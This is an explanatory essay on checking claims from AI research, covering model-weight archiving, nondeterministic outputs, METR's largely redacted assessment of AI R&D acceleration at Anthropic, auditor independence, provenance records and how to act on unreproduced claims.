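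Companies can prevent such losses by archiving a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. But an archive is useful to outsiders only if the company also lets them run the model, or lets an auditor run it for them.

An archived model would also not be enough to repeat an agent's work, because agents read web pages, search databases and run other people's software, all of which change. Somebody would have to save everything the agent read and the versions of its tools.

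### Why identical runs give different answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Users can often switch this off so the model always picks the most likely word, but its answers to the same question may still differ. In 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

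A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order and got 1,000 identical answers, though the model ran more slowly.

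Exact repetition is therefore possible, but usually only the company running the servers can arrange it. In a search lasting many hours, one different word can send an agent to a different database or question, so a failed rerun is only weak evidence against what the agent found. Testing the finding directly is usually better. For example, a biologist can check the phage DNA for the repeats Claude reported.

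A direct test can't show how reliable the system is, though. For that, people need a full count of its runs.

### Evidence that a company keeps to itself

The most difficult recent case concerns the speed of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

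Nobody outside the two organizations can fully check this conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic for the estimate. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

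The published part uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers can conclude from these figures that progress has probably sped up, but not whether it has sped up by a little or a lot.

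METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The index is little use for checking that figure, because it measures how good the models are, not why they improved.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the hidden evidence would make METR's case stronger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he takes METR to be implying that the public argument is only the part it was allowed to make. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) His reading is reasonable, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might have started an argument among experts without settling the question.

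Anthropic gives a serious reason for the redactions. It says the redacted information could help other developers move faster, which would add to the acceleration that worries METR's readers.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in a letter titled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

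Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's stated concern is a reason not to publish the evidence, but it applies much less to sharing it with a committee that agrees to keep it secret. The remaining risk is a leak, which becomes more likely with each additional reader. The committee might also lack staff who can interpret the data, so it would probably learn more if it appointed two or three technical experts to read the report.

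### What auditors can catch

METR's access revealed information that Anthropic's public documents left out. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

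The public sentence was therefore defensible but misleading, since most readers would not take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.97. The difference matters because a large enough acceleration is a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

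Auditors can also judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing.

Auditors can't find problems in information a company doesn't show them. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. It did so midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

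Auditors may also depend on the company they examine. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One member of the team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR itself warns that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. This removes one source of bias, but evaluators still depend on the company for future access.

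Finally, somebody has to check the auditor. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, addressed this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September before the assessment came out. Cotra accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with choosing friendly ones.

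The November assessment falls short of that standard on its most important conclusion. If Anthropic can't publish the evidence, it could show the same evidence to a second evaluator who has not discussed it with METR. A disagreement between the two evaluators would show how much the estimate depends on METR's judgment, though agreement would not prove the estimate right.

### What a record of the work can show

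A provenance record is a log of the prompts, data, code, runs and human decisions behind a result. The robot scientist Adam had one in 2009, when it worked out which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. Ross King and his colleagues, who built Adam, stored its hypotheses, experiments and conclusions in a form that a computer could search. They linked these to 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth, so a sceptic could trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it.

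Builders of newer systems usually publish less. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that 83 percent had released their code, but only 38 percent had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. (A random seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so reusing it repeats them.) Even with the code, readers need the log to see what the system did when it produced the result.

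A good record would have exposed several problems described earlier by showing where BACON's planetary distances came from, how often Lenat's interests influenced AM, and how many papers Sakana's experts rejected before choosing three. It would not have revealed the errors in the A-Lab's analysis of its materials, because the laboratory could have recorded every step correctly and still misread the X-ray patterns. A record can also be incomplete. If a company keeps it and decides which parts to publish, readers have to trust the company not to leave out anything important.

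Registering a hypothesis and a plan in advance creates a dated record of both. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later. Registration is a likely cause of the drop because it stops researchers from picking a favourable outcome after seeing the results, though other changes in medicine over those years may also have contributed.

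People can register a finding without revealing it. In 1610 Galileo sent Kepler a scrambled Latin sentence. Unscrambled, it said that he had observed the highest planet to be triple, which was how Saturn's rings looked in his telescope. The letters established his priority while he went on observing. (Kepler tried to solve the puzzle and wrongly concluded that Mars had two moons, which happens to be true.)

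The modern equivalent is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document changes the code, and nobody can work out the document from the code. If Mestre had published a hash of his notes when he first saw the repeats, he could now prove when he had found them. Anthropic could publish a hash of the evidence it redacted, so that anyone who later sees the evidence can confirm that nobody has altered it.

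A hash proves only that a document existed on a certain date. It can't show whether the contents are true or whether Claude had learned from Mestre's conversations. Readers would also need to know about every entry, as with the register for AI scientists described earlier. Otherwise, somebody could hash ten conflicting predictions and reveal only the correct one.

### What journals, arXiv and the law require

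As of late 2026, the rules mostly cover disclosure of AI use and do little to make results reproducible. Many journals ask authors to say where and how they used AI, but Jimenez and colleagues describe this disclosure as voluntary in practice and impossible to police. Publishers broadly agree that an AI system can't be an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. Jimenez and colleagues would also attach a machine-readable provenance record to papers that used AI agents, along with software that lets others rerun the whole analysis.

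Leading journals have rules about sharing data and code, but editors can make exceptions. In May 2024, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, without the program's code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. The company released the code that November.

arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, asks authors to report significant use of generative AI and holds them responsible for everything in the paper. In 2026 it began to penalize authors who submit unchecked AI errors, such as references to papers that don't exist. This is easy to enforce, because anyone can look up a reference. But a fabricated reference is usually a sign of carelessness, and a careful author can post a result that nobody could reproduce without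 breaking the rule.

Laws on AI mainly cover safety, not science. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years, which would make a later investigation possible. The law probably doesn't cover the November assessment, because it applies to a developer's own documents and METR published the assessment.

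The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. But the Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, so an AI scientist a university develops for its own laboratory may not be covered.

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of most drug trials to register them publicly and later report the results. No comparable rule applies to an AI agent's search through a database.

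Companies have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic says that signatories of the September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an auditor does not settle what the auditor may see or publish, which is what the dispute over METR's report was about.

### Acting before anyone can check

People often have to decide what to do about a claim before anyone has reproduced it. One position is to give the claim no weight until someone has. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". He was writing about what scientists should accept, but the rule also appeals to overseers because it is simple and gives companies a reason to publish their evidence.

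The other position is to weigh the claim by its evidence and by how much harm a mistake would do. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure people need to be before accepting a claim depends on how serious an error would be. He compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence before selling the drug than before selling the buckles.

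Acting on a claim nobody can reproduce sometimes carries little risk. Suppose an AI scientist reported that a laboratory could stir a mixture for two hours instead of six and get the same product, but the company has since retired the model and nobody kept the logs. Trying the shorter time will save the laboratory $2,000 over a year if the report is right. If it is wrong, the laboratory will lose one $100 batch and notice the same day.

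Someone who gives the report no weight will keep stirring for six hours, while someone who weighs it will try two hours as long as it has about a 5 percent chance of being right, because 5 percent of $2,000 is $100. Trying two hours is clearly better here. A strict sceptic could do so too by calling the first short batch an experiment, since using a claim is almost the same as testing it when errors are cheap and quickly visible.

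Now suppose a company wants to release a model, and its main evidence that the model won't help anyone build a biological weapon is a study by AI agents that nobody can repeat. Assume the release would earn $1 billion, but if the study is wrong and someone uses the model to build a weapon, the disaster would cost $500 billion. The company wouldn't release the model if it gave the study no weight, and weighing the study leads to the same decision unless the chance of disaster is below 1 in 500. An unreproduced study can't justify that much confidence, particularly when even the best AI reviewers miss many errors.

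The two positions differ most when the unreproduced claim is a warning. If a government gives METR's estimate no weight, it will plan as if AI research had not accelerated. It may have to wait a long time for a reproduction because the company controls the evidence. The rule then rewards secrecy, since a company could keep regulators from acting on a danger by redacting the proof of it. For reassuring claims, the rule encourages disclosure, because a company that wants people to believe its model is safe has to show them why.

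Weighing a warning should include checking what supports it. Otherwise, any alarming rumour could justify action as long as the imagined harm is large enough, which is the strongest objection to weighing warnings. METR saw internal data, gave a wide range instead of a single figure, and had publicly criticized Anthropic's reasoning before. The public index points in the same direction. Anthropic says it broadly agrees with the conclusions, but this is weaker support than it seems, because a company may be happy for investors to hear that its progress has doubled.

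Cancer research shows that a claim nobody can check can still be worth acting on. In 2012 Glenn Begley, formerly of the drug company Amgen, and Lee Ellis reported that Amgen's scientists had been able to confirm only 6 of 53 landmark studies. Confidentiality agreements kept Begley and Ellis from identifying the studies, so nobody could check the figure, and it remains unconfirmed. Funders and journals still tightened their standards, partly because of the report. They were right to act on the warning. In 2021 a public project repeated 50 cancer experiments and found that the effects were typically 85 percent smaller than in the original papers.

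The tighter standards were also modest enough to do little harm if the warning was wrong. People who act on an unreproduced claim should prefer steps they can reverse, and should record which decisions depend on the claim so they can revisit those decisions if it fails. Steps that produce more evidence are better still. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and Byrne has asked for it in confidence. Granting either request would do little harm compared with a mistake about how fast AI is improving, and would let someone else check METR's estimate.
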